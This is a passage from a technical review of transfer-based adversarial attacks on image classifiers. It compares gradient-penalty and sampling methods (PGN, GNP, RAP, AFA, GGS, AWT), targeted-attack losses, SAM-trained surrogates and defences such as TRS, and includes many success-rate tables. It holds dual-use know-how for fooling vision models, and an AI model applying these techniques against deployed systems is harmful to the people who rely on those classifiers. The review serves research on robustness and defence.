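| ResNet-50 | 79.9 | 85.6 | 87.2 | 90.1 |
| ResNet-101 | 75.5 | 81.6 | 87.2 | 88.6 |
| Inception-v3, adversarially trained (ens3) | 62.1 | 64.4 | 70.5 | 71.1 |
| Inception-ResNet-v2, adversarially trained | 43.2 | 46.2 | 48.6 | 50.2 |
| ViT-B/16 (transformer) | 46.0 | 50.7 | 54.3 | 55.4 |
| PiT-S (transformer) | 44.3 | 51.2 | 57.4 | 58.7 |
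| Gradients per sample | 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 |

Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference between the first and third columns to the flatness term. The comparison can't support this, because the third column also uses four gradients per sample instead of one. A fair test would set λ_f to zero and keep the sum of four gradients. Given the weights, removing the term should hardly change the results.

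The first two columns also come close to the missing test, which would run PGN without its penalty against adversarially trained models. Here PGN's second gradient adds about 6 points on the two ResNets and 5 to 7 on the transformers, but only 2 to 3 on the adversarially trained models, where sampling alone provides most of PGN's success.

A further experiment suggests that where the extra gradients are taken matters more than the flatness formula. Zhang and colleagues tried replacing their finite difference with a central or a backward one. Success on Inception-v4 was 95.2% with the original version, 94.2% with the central one and 91.0% with the backward one. On one adversarially trained model, the rates were 73.0%, 68.9% and 63.5%. All three should perform about equally if the attack only used them to estimate a derivative with a weight of 0.003. The backward version presumably takes the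 extra gradients uphill, so adding them would reward steepness, whereas adding downhill gradients penalises steepness.

Zhang and colleagues report that intermediate values of β give better transfer than either measure alone, which doesn't fit this account. At the stated λ_f, moving β from 0 to 1 changes the weights by only about 0.3%, which should make no visible difference. Either the reported differences are noise, or the code weights the terms differently from the paper.

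### Comparing the attacks and their measures of flatness

PGN provides a check on whether these papers' success rates are comparable. Three teams ran it from Inception-v3 with the same budget, and their results agree to within about a point. In per cent:

| Team | Attack | Inception-ResNet-v2 | Inception-v3, adversarially trained (ens3) | Inception-ResNet-v2, adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
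| Ge and colleagues | RAP | 79.3 | 56.9 | 31.9 |
| | PGN | 89.5 | 64.6 | 45.3 |
| NHTR paper | RAP | 76.2 | 54.3 | 38.7 |
| | PGN | 89.6 | 65.4 | 45.5 |
| | NHTR | 94.2 | 70.8 | 50.5 |
| Zhang and colleagues | RAP | 80.1 | 17.0 | 8.3 |
| | PGN | 89.6 | 64.4 | 46.2 |
| | AFA | 95.4 | 73.0 | 50.9 |

NHTR and AFA perform almost equally, although one cancels the gradient penalty and the other doubles it. Both use PGN's random sampling and compute additional gradients around each sample. Drawing more samples probably wouldn't have the same effect, since PGN gains little beyond about twelve. The additional gradients may help because they cover directions in which the loss changes quickly, which random points mostly miss.

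RAP's results vary far more across papers than PGN's. Its success rate on the first adversarially trained model is 57% in one paper and 17% in another. Zhang and colleagues ran RAP for 400 steps with a late start, and settings like these probably explain at least some of the gap. A large lead over RAP on adversarially trained models is therefore weak evidence that a new attack is effective.

Which attack finds flatter maxima also depends on how flatness is measured. The earlier paper by Qiu and colleagues measured the average slope around the adversarial example on ResNet-50 and found RAP's examples flatter than PGN's. PGN's are flatter when measured by the trace of the Hessian on Inception-v3. The surrogate may account for some of this difference, but the average slope over nearby points and the curvature at one point are different quantities, and an image can score well on one and badly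 on the other. The MEF, NHTR and AFA papers also plot the loss around a few adversarial examples along two random directions, and each paper's own attack has the flattest surface in its plots.

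## What the penalty costs on the surrogate

A gradient penalty gives up some loss, so it should make an attack weaker on the surrogate. Untargeted success rates hardly show this, because almost any attack fools the surrogate nearly every time. Targeted attacks are harder because they have to produce one particular wrong label, and those that search for flat regions fail on the surrogate much more often.

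### The price of a smaller gradient

Let G(x) be the measure of gradient size that the attack penalises. Let x₀ be the permitted picture with the highest loss, and x₁ the one with the highest J − λG. Since x₁ does at least as well as x₀ on the penalised objective,

J(x₀) − J(x₁) ≤ λ · [G(x₀) − G(x₁)].

The left side is the loss the attacker gives up, and the bracket is the reduction in gradient size. The weight λ is therefore the most loss the attacker will give up per unit of reduction. With GNP's λ of 0.008, the gradient has to shrink by at least 125 for each unit of loss given up. For PGN, the minimum is about 320 if the code uses the L2 norm, but only 0.6 if it divides by the mean absolute gradient.

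The inequality compares the best possible images, but real attacks stop after a fixed number of steps. A penalised attack could therefore reach a higher surrogate loss than a plain one if the penalty led it past a poor local maximum.

A network with only two labels shows when the penalty gets in the way. Let m be the raw score of the wrong label minus that of the correct one, s the size of m's gradient, and p the probability of the correct label. The loss gradient then has size (1 − p)s. As long as the raw scores are linear in the pixels, s is constant, and the penalty changes the push uphill to

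(1 − p)s · (1 − λps).

The penalty removes a share λps of the push. This share is largest on the clean picture, where p is close to 1, and about a hundredth as large at p = 0.01. The penalty therefore interferes mainly before the attack has succeeded. Even this early weakening doesn't change the step of a sign-based attack unless λps exceeds 1, which would reverse the step. With GNP's λ, this requires a slope s above 125. Real networks have many labels and kinks in their surfaces, so the penalty affects them more than this calculation shows. But the calculation suggests why an attack with a penalty can still fool the surrogate.

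### Success rates at their ceiling

PGN fooled the four surrogates Ge and colleagues tested between 99.6% and 100% of the time. In tests by Wu and colleagues, attacks with GNP fooled the surrogate more than 99.9% of the time at every budget. At the smallest, 4/255, MI-FGSM fooled it 99.94% of the time without the penalty and 100% with it.

These success rates can't reveal a moderate weakening of the attack, because an untargeted attack succeeds as soon as any wrong label has a higher probability than the correct one. ImageNet classifiers usually choose among 1,000 labels, so any loss above 6.9 (the natural logarithm of 1,000) guarantees a mistake, because the correct label then has a probability below 1 in 1,000 and some other label must have a higher one. An attack's loss could therefore fall from 20 to 7 on every picture without changing its perfect success rate. A budget small enough for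 the plain attack to fail fairly often would be a better test, and 4/255 is evidently not small enough when the attack takes a hundred steps.

Attacking several surrogates at once also makes the task harder. Niu and colleagues made examples on ResNet-50, Inception-v3 and the vision transformer ViT-B together, as well as on each model alone. Untargeted success rates on the surrogates are in per cent:

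| Surrogate | MI-FGSM | GRA | PGN | GGS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 alone | 99.8 | 96.9 | 98.6 | 99.3 |
| ViT-B alone | 100.0 | 99.3 | 99.1 | 100.0 |
| ResNet-50 in the ensemble | 99.4 | 97.3 | 95.8 | 99.3 |
| ViT-B in the ensemble | 98.3 | 95.7 | 93.0 | 99.2 |

(All four attacks fool Inception-v3 at least 99.8% of the time in both settings.)

In the ensemble, PGN does 3.6 points worse than MI-FGSM on ResNet-50 and 5.3 points worse on ViT-B. Most of this drop probably comes from the random sampling, since GRA samples without a penalty and also does worse than MI-FGSM. In Niu and colleagues' experiments, random sampling alone fooled the ResNet-50 surrogate 97.3% of the time, slightly less often than PGN did.

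### Lower peaks on the surrogate

Niu and colleagues also plotted the surrogate's loss around the finished adversarial examples, averaged over 32 images. Random sampling gives a flatter surface than MI-FGSM. PGN's surface is flatter still, but its highest loss is lower than that of random sampling alone. This is more direct evidence of a trade-off between flatness and loss than any of the success rates.

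They attribute the lower peak to the unstable gradients that fully random sampling produces. That can't be the whole explanation, because the attack with the higher peak also samples at random. Two other possible causes are the penalty and the wider neighbourhood that PGN probably sampled, which smooths the surface more. Running PGN without its penalty at the same radius would distinguish between these two causes.

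### How strong a penalty and how long a step

PGN's transfer peaks at δ = 0.5, possibly because a stronger penalty lowers the surrogate loss too much for the extra flatness to compensate. GNP's gain shows no such peak for β between 0.6 and 1.6.

The threshold at which GNP reverses a pixel's push may explain why. With g₁ for the gradient at the picture, g₂ for the one slightly uphill, and r = 0.01, the thresholds are:

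| β | Combination | g₂/g₁ needed for a reversal | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.6g₁ − 0.6g₂ | 2.67 | 0.006 |
| 0.8 | 1.8g₁ − 0.8g₂ | 2.25 | 0.008 |
| 1.6 | 2.6g₁ − 1.6g₂ | 1.63 | 0.016 |

I-FGSM uses only the signs of the gradient, so raising β from 0.6 to 1.6 affects only the pixels whose gradient grows by a factor of between 1.63 and 2.67 over a very short uphill step, and there may not be many of them. At much larger values of β, the growth factor needed to reverse a pixel's update approaches 1. The attack would then reverse every pixel whose gradient grows at all over that step, and would hardly be optimizing for a higher loss.

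The two sweeps are hard to reconcile if PGN uses the L2 norm. Its λ would be only about 0.006 at δ = 1, roughly where GNP's good range begins, so the penalty would be too strong for PGN at a weight that works well for GNP. If PGN's code divides by the mean absolute gradient, λ at δ = 1 is about 3.2, and an excessive penalty is a more plausible cause of the decline. The tests also used different surrogates, budgets and numbers of steps, which may explain the mismatch.

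Of the step lengths Wu and colleagues tried, r = 0.01 was the most stable. Too large an r makes the Taylor approximation inaccurate, which misdirects the update. For example, if the surface had regular ripples of length r, the two gradients would be equal and the formula would give zero curvature, however steep the ripples were. Varying r with β fixed also changes λ, so the results reflect both changes.

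### Guiding the samples uphill

Niu and colleagues describe the trade-off as a balance between exploitation, which means reaching a high loss, and exploration, which means searching the neighbourhood for flat regions. In their view momentum attacks do too much of the first and sampling attacks too much of the second. Their attack, GGS, is meant to balance the two. Where random sampling uses the point x + p, with random noise p, GGS uses

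x + |p| · sign(g),

where g is the gradient at the previous sample and the multiplication is pixel by pixel. The distances remain random, while the directions come from the last gradient. (The first sample has no predecessor, so its direction is random.)

They compared this with a version that takes its directions from the running sum of all previous gradients in the same step. Success rates are in per cent:

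| Direction of each sample | ResNet-50 (surrogate) | Average of eight targets |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 97.3 | 63.7 |
| Running sum of gradients | 97.5 | 58.8 |
| Previous gradient (GGS) | 99.3 | 79.9 |

The running sum changes little from one sample to the next, so the samples all lie in similar directions and explore less. Using only the previous gradient raises success on both the surrogate and the targets, so random sampling was weakening the attack on the surrogate unnecessarily. The changes to the images are about the same size as PGN's (average L2 norm 18.2 versus 18.4), so a larger overall change doesn't explain the gain.

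GGS doesn't have this advantage with every surrogate. Over ten runs from ResNet-50, it averaged 85.1% on six models including the surrogate, compared with 76.4% for the neighbourhood-sampling attack of Qiu, Duan and colleagues. From Inception-v3, GGS averaged 69.6% and the neighbourhood-sampling attack averaged 70.4%.

The result is hard to reconcile with the reasoning behind gradient penalties. Adding gradients from just uphill should favor steepness, yet GGS aims its samples uphill and transfers better than PGN. This is probably because its steps are long. With ζ = 2ε, a typical sample lies about 37 from the current picture (L2 distance, with pixel values scaled to 0–1), further than the adversarial example can be from the original. A step that long can overshoot a peak. Past the peak, the gradient points back, so the next sample lands in the opposite direction from the current picture.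 Niu and colleagues do observe some oscillation before the directions settle.

### Targeted attacks remove the ceiling

*Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2024), a study of targeted attacks, notes that an untargeted attack amounts to a targeted one aimed at the easiest label. Wu and colleagues expected GNP to need only a small change to the loss function for targeted attacks, but left the test to future work, and Ge and colleagues report only untargeted results. Niu and colleagues did run PGN with chosen labels. Their targeted success rates from ResNet-50, in per cent, were:

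| Attack | ResNet-50 (surrogate) | Average of eight targets |
|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 98.1 | 0.0 |
| RAP | 26.4 | 0.1 |
| GRA | 67.7 | 1.2 |
| PGN | 49.5 | 1.5 |
| PGN with GGS's sampling | 73.3 | 5.2 |
| GGS | 90.7 | 8.5 |

(The paper's own averages include the surrogate, which puts MI-FGSM ahead of PGN even though it almost never transfers.)

Half of PGN's examples fail on the surrogate used to generate them, as do almost three quarters of RAP's. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, however, RAP's untargeted success on ResNet-50 is 99.9%. PGN still transfers better than MI-FGSM, so some loss of success on the surrogate is worth accepting.

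The last two rows come closest to isolating the effect of the penalty. PGN with guided sampling is 17 points worse than GGS on the surrogate and 3.3 points worse on the target models. In the untargeted test, the same combination is 1.2 points better than GGS on the target models. The penalty may therefore be a poor choice for targeted attacks, but the two attacks may also have sampled within different radii.

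### When a small gradient means saturation

The usual targeted attack minimises the cross-entropy −log p, where p is now the surrogate's probability for the chosen label. The gradient with respect to that label's raw score, or logit, is p − 1, which is only −0.01 at p = 0.99. The gradients on the other logits are the other labels' probabilities, which add up to 1 − p, so the whole input gradient shrinks as p approaches 1. An untargeted attack has this problem only before it succeeds.

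An invented example with two labels shows how misleading this can be. The margin is the chosen label's logit minus the other one's.

| | Picture A | Picture B |
|---|---|---|
| Margin | 10 | 2 |
| Fall in margin per unit of distance | 50 | 1 |
| Probability of the chosen label | 99.995% | 88% |
| Size of the cross-entropy gradient | 0.002 | 0.12 |
| Margin after a shift of 0.2 straight downhill | 0 | 1.8 |

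A's gradient at the picture is about one-fiftieth of B's, yet a shift of 0.2 removes A's whole margin. Penalizing the gradient at the picture favors A, but penalizing the largest gradient within 0.2 of the picture would favor B, because A's gradient reaches 25 at that distance.

The penalty also no longer steers the attack. In the earlier two-label calculation, it multiplied the untargeted push by 1 − λps, weakening it. For a targeted attack, it multiplies the push by 1 + λps, where p is the chosen label's probability, so the penalty pushes in the same direction as the attack. Raising p shrinks the gradient without making the logits change more slowly.

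Saturation also affects how much each sample counts when an attack averages raw gradients, as PGN does. In a targeted attack, a sample with p = 0.99 is weighted by 0.01 and a sample with p = 0.01 by 0.99, so the average mostly reflects noisy images on which the attack is still failing. This could be one reason PGN and GRA do so much worse than MI-FGSM on the surrogate, although Niu and colleagues don't name the loss function they used for targeted attacks.

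### Logit losses

*On Success and Simplicity* (Zhao, Liu and Larson, 2020) proposed maximising the chosen label's logit directly. *Improving Transferable Targeted Adversarial Attack via Normalized Logit Calibration* (2024) points out that the gradient on that logit then always has the same size, so it can't saturate. Zhao, Liu and Larson also blamed poor targeted transfer on the habit of using only a few steps. Niu and colleagues ran every attack except RAP for ten steps, so their results may understate what the other attacks can do.

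Weng, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Logit Margin Matters*, measured what happens on the surrogate. They tracked the logits of 50 targeted examples made on ResNet-50. Under cross-entropy the margin over the other labels rises quickly and then levels off, after which all the leading logits fall together. Under the logit loss the margin keeps growing. They also tested a third option, which divides all logits by a temperature T before computing the cross-entropy. With two labels and T = 5, a margin of 10 acts like a margin of 2, so 1 − p is 0.12 instead of 0.00005. Targeted success on DenseNet-121, in per cent, was:

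| Loss | 20 steps | 100 steps | 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 27.0 | 40.2 | 42.7 |
| Logit | 31.4 | 64.0 | 71.8 |
| Cross-entropy with T = 5 | 33.3 | 69.9 | 77.8 |

Attacks that keep raising the surrogate margin also keep improving on the target, which doesn't fit the idea that a strong attack on the surrogate harms transfer. The benefit is largest for difficult labels. When the chosen label was the second most likely one, cross-entropy succeeded 77.4% of the time and the version with T = 5 succeeded 91.3% of the time. For the least likely label, the rates were 7.0% and 58.8%. However, the choice of surrogate matters more than the choice of loss. None of the three losses succeeded more than 3.3% of the time when attacks were transferred from Inception-v3 to DenseNet-121.

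These attacks keep only the sign of the gradient, so its size can't be the whole problem. Its direction also changes. Ordinary cross-entropy pushes the image away from the labels that still have some probability, usually one or two close rivals. A higher temperature spreads the push over more labels. At a very high temperature, all labels count about equally, and Weng and colleagues show that the direction becomes nearly that of the logit loss. Success after 300 steps at T = 100 was 72.3%, almost the same as for the logit loss, so the best temperature lies between 1, which is ordinary cross-entropy, and 100.

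A logit loss would solve the saturation problem for a gradient penalty, since a small gradient would then mean that the logit changes slowly. But a ReLU network's logits are linear between kinks, so an exact penalty would have no effect, and a finite-difference approximation would work only where its step crosses a kink. The step length would therefore matter more than it does with cross-entropy.

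The weight λ would probably need retuning as well. *Enhancing the Self-Universality for Transferable Targeted Attacks* (2022) added a feature similarity term to two targeted attacks, and the gain was smaller with the logit loss. The paper attributes this to the logit dominating the sum, because it can grow without limit and the similarity can't. A gradient penalty has no upper limit either, but a λ tuned for cross-entropy could still be far too small or too large for the logit loss.

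## Gradient size in the surrogate and target models

A gradient penalty makes the surrogate's gradient small around the finished adversarial example. Other work on transfer also deals with gradient size, but at different points or in different models. An attacker can change the surrogate's typical gradient at ordinary pictures only by choosing or training another surrogate. The attacker can't change the target's typical gradient, but a large one helps the attack. Whether smaller gradients improve transfer therefore depends on which model's gradient is measured and at which picture.

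### The first-order transfer formula

*Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis et al., 2018) calculates how much a small step computed on the surrogate raises the target's loss. Let g_S and g_T be the input gradients of the surrogate and target at the original image, and let ε be the maximum L2 length of the change.

1. If the surrogate's loss is roughly linear, the best step has length ε and points along the surrogate's gradient: δ = ε · g_S/‖g_S‖.
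2. If the target's loss is also roughly linear, this step raises it by δ · g_T, the sum of the products of matching entries.
3. Substituting the first expression into the second gives

rise in the target's loss ≈ ε · ‖g_T‖ · cos θ,

where θ is the angle between the two gradients. The cosine is called the gradient alignment. It is 1 when the gradients point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular.

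Suppose a two-pixel picture has surrogate gradient g_S = (3, 4) and target gradient g_T = (2, 0), and ε is 0.5. The step is (0.3, 0.4), which raises the target's loss by 0.3 × 2 = 0.6. The formula gives the same result, because the target's gradient has length 2 and the cosine is 0.6. An attacker with full access to the target would step along g_T and raise the loss by 1.0. Making the surrogate's gradient ten times larger doesn't change the result, because the attack divides that gradient by its length. Doubling the target's gradient doubles the gain from 0.6 to 1.2. If the target's gradient were (4, −3), the gain would be zero, even though this gradient is 2.5 times as long as (2, 0).

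Image attacks usually limit the change to each pixel separately, so they change each pixel by ε times the sign of the surrogate's gradient. This raises the target's loss at pixels where the two models' gradients have the same sign and lowers it at the others. If the agreeing pixels carry 60% of the target's total absolute gradient, the attack raises the target's loss by 60 − 40 = 20% of what it would with full access to the target.

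The formula doesn't account for a gradient penalty on the example, because if the surrogate's loss were linear, its gradient would be the same everywhere and the penalty would be constant. The formula describes the start of the attack, when a large target gradient makes the loss rise quickly. Flatness matters at the end, when a small gradient means that a mismatch between the models weakens the attack only slightly.

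### Small gradients protect the target

Demontis and colleagues tested the formula on small classifiers that separate handwritten eights from nines. They trained targets and surrogates on separate sets of 5,900 pictures. For each type of model, including neural networks with two hidden layers, they compared a strongly regularised version with a weakly regularised one. (Regularisation discourages a model from fitting its training data too closely, for example by keeping the weights small.)

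For every type of model attacked with full access, the strongly regularised version had smaller input gradients and was harder to fool than the weakly regularised one. This pattern doesn't hold across types, since the weakly regularised logistic classifier had the largest gradients of all but wasn't the easiest model to fool.

Gradient alignment also predicted transfer. When the cosine between the surrogate's and target's gradients was higher, the changes computed on the two models were more alike, and the transfer attack came closer to the success of a direct one. Demontis and colleagues found the same main patterns in a test on Android malware. However, an attacker without access to the target can't measure alignment, because that requires the target's gradient.

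Demontis and colleagues advise attackers to use a strongly regularised surrogate. Attacks made on such surrogates transferred better on average, even when the surrogates had only a fifth of the training data. Regularisation therefore helps the attacker when applied to the surrogate, although it hinders the attacker when applied to the target. They explain the better transfer by how much the surrogate's loss on a given picture varies when they retrain it on a fresh sample of data. If the loss surface changes a great deal, its peaks move, and an example at one of them probably won't work on another model. This resembles the argument for flat maxima, but the remedy is to use a model whose loss varies less with the training sample, rather than to look for a flatter maximum.

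The advice doesn't carry over fully to larger networks. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, trained surrogates on adversarial examples of different strengths. Weak adversarial training improved transfer, but strong adversarial training reduced it, even though the surrogates kept getting smoother, meaning that their input gradients changed less between nearby images. They attribute this to adversarial training also turning the surrogate's gradients away from those of ordinary targets. This lowers cos θ in the formula, and past some point it reduces transfer more than the extra smoothness improves it.

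### Training models with dissimilar gradients

Defenders can use the formula to detect attacks. If two models have perpendicular gradients, a small step that makes one misclassify an input should leave the other's loss unchanged, so a difference between their predictions can reveal the attack.

Adam, Smirnov and colleagues (2019), in *Reducing Adversarial Example Transferability Using Gradient Regularization*, trained pairs of small networks this way on handwritten digits. They alternated between the usual classification loss and a similarity loss,

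L_cos = cos²(∇f₁, ∇f₂),

where f₁ and f₂ are the probabilities that the two models give the correct label. Squaring the cosine makes zero the minimum, so the gradients become perpendicular instead of opposite.

The average cosine on test images fell from 0.209 to 0.002, and accuracy fell by about 0.2 points. With I-FGSM, transfer between the two models fell from 26.8% to 11.7% in one direction and from 31.1% to 13.3% in the other. The models had the same architecture, so differences in architecture didn't cause these reductions.

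An attacker who knows both models can follow the average of their gradients. Adam and colleagues say that this requires double the perturbation, but the increase is smaller if the attacker uses the whole budget. The average of two perpendicular gradients of equal length lies at 45° to each, and cos 45° is 0.71, so the attacker needs a step only 1.41 times as long as for one model.

They also tried gradients that point in opposite directions. This should protect even better, because a small step that lowers one model's confidence raises the other's. But transfer rose to 43.5% and 48.7%. They suggest that the gradients weren't exactly opposite or that the attack overshot. Overshooting is plausible because their limit was 1.0 per pixel, which is the whole range if pixel values run from 0 to 1. A linear approximation at the original picture can't be reliable over that distance.

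### Why small gradients can give false security

Adam and colleagues warn that a model with small gradients can look safe only because a simple attack needs a larger budget to fool it. They recommend that papers on defences report gradient sizes alongside the attack's settings.

Saturation can also make gradients small. With two labels, the gradient of the correct label's probability p has size p(1 − p)s, where s is the slope of the margin between the raw scores. If the margin is 2, multiplying all raw scores by 5 makes this gradient about 460 times smaller. This doesn't change the model's decisions or the distance to the decision boundary, so the model is no harder to fool, provided that the attack can still compute the gradient's direction.

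To study the effect of size separately, Adam and colleagues trained pairs of models with different gradient sizes. In the table, the gentle model always has a gradient of size 0.1, and transfer rates are in per cent:

| Gradient size of the steep model | From gentle to steep | From steep to gentle |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 82.4 | 82.3 |
| 1.0 | 83.4 | 56.0 |
| 3.0 | 78.3 | 27.8 |
| 5.0 | 75.7 | 17.6 |
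| 7.0 | 76.8 | 14.3 |

The formula predicts the asymmetry. The angle between the gradients is the same in both directions, so the loss should rise more in the model with the larger gradient. But the target's gradient size is 0.1 in every row, so the formula alone doesn't explain why the last column falls from 82.3% to 14.3%. The cause must lie in the surrogate, whose gradients may have become less aligned with the target's as the surrogate got steeper, or may have changed direction too quickly to guide a large step.

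### TRS

Dissimilar gradients at the training pictures don't guarantee that two models make different mistakes. Their decision boundaries could zigzag close together while crossing at right angles almost everywhere, and the same picture would then fool both. *TRS* (Transferability Reduced Smooth, 2021) therefore trains several models to have dissimilar gradients and smooth loss surfaces. On a smooth surface, perpendicular gradients at a picture better predict what happens further away. The paper also proves bounds on transfer that depend on both properties.

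For each pair of models, F and G, the method adds this to the usual training loss:

L_TRS = λ_a · |cos(∇J_F(x), ∇J_G(x))| + λ_b · max [‖∇J_F(x′)‖ + ‖∇J_G(x′)‖],

where x′ ranges over a box around the training picture x. The second term is close to the penalty in PGN's original objective. PGN adjusts the pixels to keep the surrogate's gradient small around a picture it misclassifies, whereas TRS adjusts the weights to keep the gradient small around pictures the models should classify correctly. TRS also searches for the largest gradient with several steps, whereas PGN's algorithm uses random points.

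The paper compares the full method with two simpler versions. The table gives the percentage of handwritten digits that the group of models still classified correctly under a 50-step attack with full access:

| Terms added in training | Budget 0.1 | Budget 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| Dissimilar gradients only | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Dissimilar gradients, small at the training picture | 73.4 | 30.2 |
| Dissimilar gradients, small throughout the neighbourhood (TRS) | 93.0 | 85.1 |

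Dissimilar gradients alone give no protection here. The difference between the last two rows is good evidence that, at least in training, it is better to penalise the largest gradient in a neighbourhood than the gradient at one point. The table doesn't isolate the contribution of the similarity term, since smaller gradients would protect the models even if their gradients were aligned. The paper reports that both terms matter and that the smoothness term contributes slightly more.

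TRS also resisted transfer attacks from separately trained surrogates. At a budget of 0.4, it classified over 85% of the digits correctly, compared with 20.2% for the next-best method. On CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.06, TRS classified just over 25% of images correctly, and every other method classified less than 6% correctly.

### Flatter weights make a better surrogate

Attackers can also smooth a surrogate by training it so that its loss is flat with respect to its weights. Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) optimizes for this kind of flatness, which differs from having small input gradients. Gubri, Cordy and Le Traon (2023) came to this approach in *Going Further* while investigating why a surrogate often transfers better if its training stops early.

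Gubri and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 for 150 epochs, or passes through the data, and cut the size of the training steps to a tenth after epochs 50 and 100. Transfer to each of ten targets peaked between epochs 51 and 55. Sharpness with respect to the weights dropped suddenly at the same time, then rose as training continued. When they moved the cut to another epoch, the peak in transfer moved with it, and when they made no cut, there was no peak.

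An earlier explanation for why early stopping helps was that networks learn robust features, which other networks share, before brittle ones. Gubri and colleagues tested this on two datasets that other researchers had altered, one to contain mostly robust features and the other mostly brittle ones. Early stopping helped about equally on both, which counts against the explanation.

Falling gradient alignment may not explain the later decline in transfer either. *Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates* (2020) found that attacks transferred better from surrogates whose gradients aligned more closely with the target's, but in many cases alignment hardly fell after transfer had peaked.

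Instead of stopping early, an attacker can train to the end with SAM. Gubri and colleagues found that it worked best with a neighbourhood radius of 0.3, six times the original setting. Average success on ten targets at a budget of 4/255, in per cent, was:

| Training of the ResNet-50 surrogate | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | Training cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, to the end | 17.8 | 56.1 | 1 |
| Ordinary, stopped early | 20.0 | 70.2 | 0.77 and 0.36 |
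| Adversarial, with tiny perturbations | 49.7 | 62.5 | 4 and 8 |
| SAM, large neighbourhood | 48.8 | 85.5 | 2 |

(The cost is relative to ordinary training. Where there are two figures, the first is for ImageNet.)

Higher surrogate accuracy doesn't explain the gain. On ImageNet, a ResNet-18 trained with the large neighbourhood classified 67.9% of ordinary pictures correctly, compared with 69.8% after ordinary training. Another form of regularisation, stronger weight decay, which keeps the weights small, reduced transfer in these experiments, although Demontis and colleagues had used it to make better surrogates from much smaller networks.

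It is less clear why flat weights help. Zhang, Hu and colleagues found that flattening the loss with respect to the weights smooths it only slightly and unreliably with respect to the pixels. But the gradients of SAM surrogates aligned better with those of other networks, so flat weights may help mainly by increasing cos θ. Penalising the surrogate's input gradient during training gave more smoothness but less alignment. The team therefore combined SAM with this penalty, and attacks made on the resulting surrogates transferred better than those made on surrogates trained by existing methods.

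### Adversarial Weight Tuning

Training a smoother surrogate requires data similar to the target's. Adversarial Weight Tuning, or AWT, by Chen, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability with Adversarial Weight Tuning*, avoids this by adjusting the surrogate during the attack, using only the picture under attack. Each step goes like this:

1. Add the surrogate's loss on the current adversarial example to its loss on the original picture.
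2. Adjust the surrogate's weights with one SAM step that lowers this sum.
3. Compute PGN's average of blended gradients on the adjusted surrogate, and take an ordinary momentum step with it.

The attack keeps training the surrogate to classify the example correctly while changing the example so that the surrogate misclassifies it. After the last step, the attack restores the surrogate's original weights.

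Chen and colleagues argue that lowering the loss on the example also lowers the input gradient there. The gradient may shrink only through saturation, as the surrogate becomes more confident. AWT could also help because the surrogate changes slightly at every step, so the example has to fool a series of related models, much as in an attack on several surrogates.

They also report a correlation of 0.93 across pictures between the size of the input gradient and that of the weight gradient, and use it to justify flattening the surface in the pixels and the weights together. But saturation shrinks both gradients on pictures that the surrogate classifies confidently, so a strong correlation is expected and doesn't show that flattening the surface in the weights also flattens it in the pixels.

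The results are better than the argument. Averaged over nine vision transformers, success rates in per cent were:

| Surrogate | MI-FGSM | PGN | AWT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 15.2 | 52.9 | 61.7 |
| ResNet-101 | 22.0 | 64.9 | 69.5 |

AWT beats PGN on every one of the nine targets from both surrogates.

### Do the gains add up?

A smoother surrogate and a flatter example seem to help largely independently, though the evidence for gradient penalties is indirect. Gubri and colleagues combined their SAM surrogate with nine existing techniques, and it improved all of them. None was GNP or PGN, but one was RAP, which also looks for flat regions around the picture. On ImageNet at a budget of 4/255, the average success rates in per cent were:

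| Attack | Ordinary surrogate | SAM surrogate | Gain from the surrogate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added technique | 17.8 | 48.8 | 31.0 |
| MI-FGSM | 26.8 | 59.6 | 32.8 |
| RAP | 26.2 | 56.2 | 30.0 |

RAP adds 8.4 points on the ordinary surrogate and keeps nearly all of that gain on the SAM surrogate, where it adds 7.4. The first row comes from a separate comparison, which appears to use the same set-up. Switching to the SAM surrogate adds about four times as much as RAP does. It also requires no extra computation per image after training, while RAP requires a new search at every step.

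AWT is a more direct test because it includes PGN's sampling and blended gradients, so its lead over PGN is what weight tuning adds. That lead is 8.8 points with ResNet-50 as the surrogate and 4.6 with ResNet-101. The comparison doesn't show what the penalty adds to weight tuning, which would require running AWT with ordinary gradients instead of blended ones.

Even the first conclusion depends on how AWT's code computes the second gradient. The printed algorithm divides by the L1 norm at this step, as PGN's does, which would make the penalty negligible. If the code does the same, the results show only that weight tuning adds to random sampling.

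## How far the gains hold across models, defences and computing budgets

Most of the success rates so far are for examples made on one convolutional network and tested on another. PGN also does well against transformers and against models that clean the picture before classifying it. Its results relative to RAP range from more than 50 points ahead to more than 10 points behind, depending on the surrogate, the target and the team that ran the test. PGN computes 40 times as many gradients as MI-FGSM.

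### Transformers and other architectures

Ge and colleagues tested adversarial examples made on Inception-v3 against four vision transformers. PGN fooled them 57.0% of the time on average, RAP 44.5% and MI-FGSM 20.7%. PGN beat MI-FGSM by 36 points, close to its 39-point lead on six convolutional targets, so the advantage carries over to transformers. However, PGN's success rate on transformers is much lower than the 87% it averages on normally trained convolutional networks.

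Zhang and colleagues, who proposed AFA, used the same surrogate and added two MLP networks, which rely on ordinary fully connected layers instead of attention or local filters. Their tests also include NCS, the neighbourhood-sampling attack by Qiu and colleagues. Success rates are in per cent:

| Target | RAP | NCS | PGN | AFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 (transformer) | 23.7 | 39.4 | 50.7 | 56.7 |
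| PiT-S (transformer) | 26.6 | 39.1 | 51.2 | 59.2 |
| MLP-Mixer | 50.3 | 56.3 | 63.3 | 65.3 |
| ResMLP | 43.3 | 54.1 | 66.3 | 72.3 |

The attacks' success rates differ much less on MLP-Mixer than on the transformers, possibly because MLP-Mixer makes more mistakes without any attack. GI-MI, a variant of MI-FGSM that builds up momentum before the attack starts, fools ViT-B/16 20.4% of the time and MLP-Mixer 46.3%. Without error rates on the unaltered images, we can't tell how much of that 46.3% is due to the attack.

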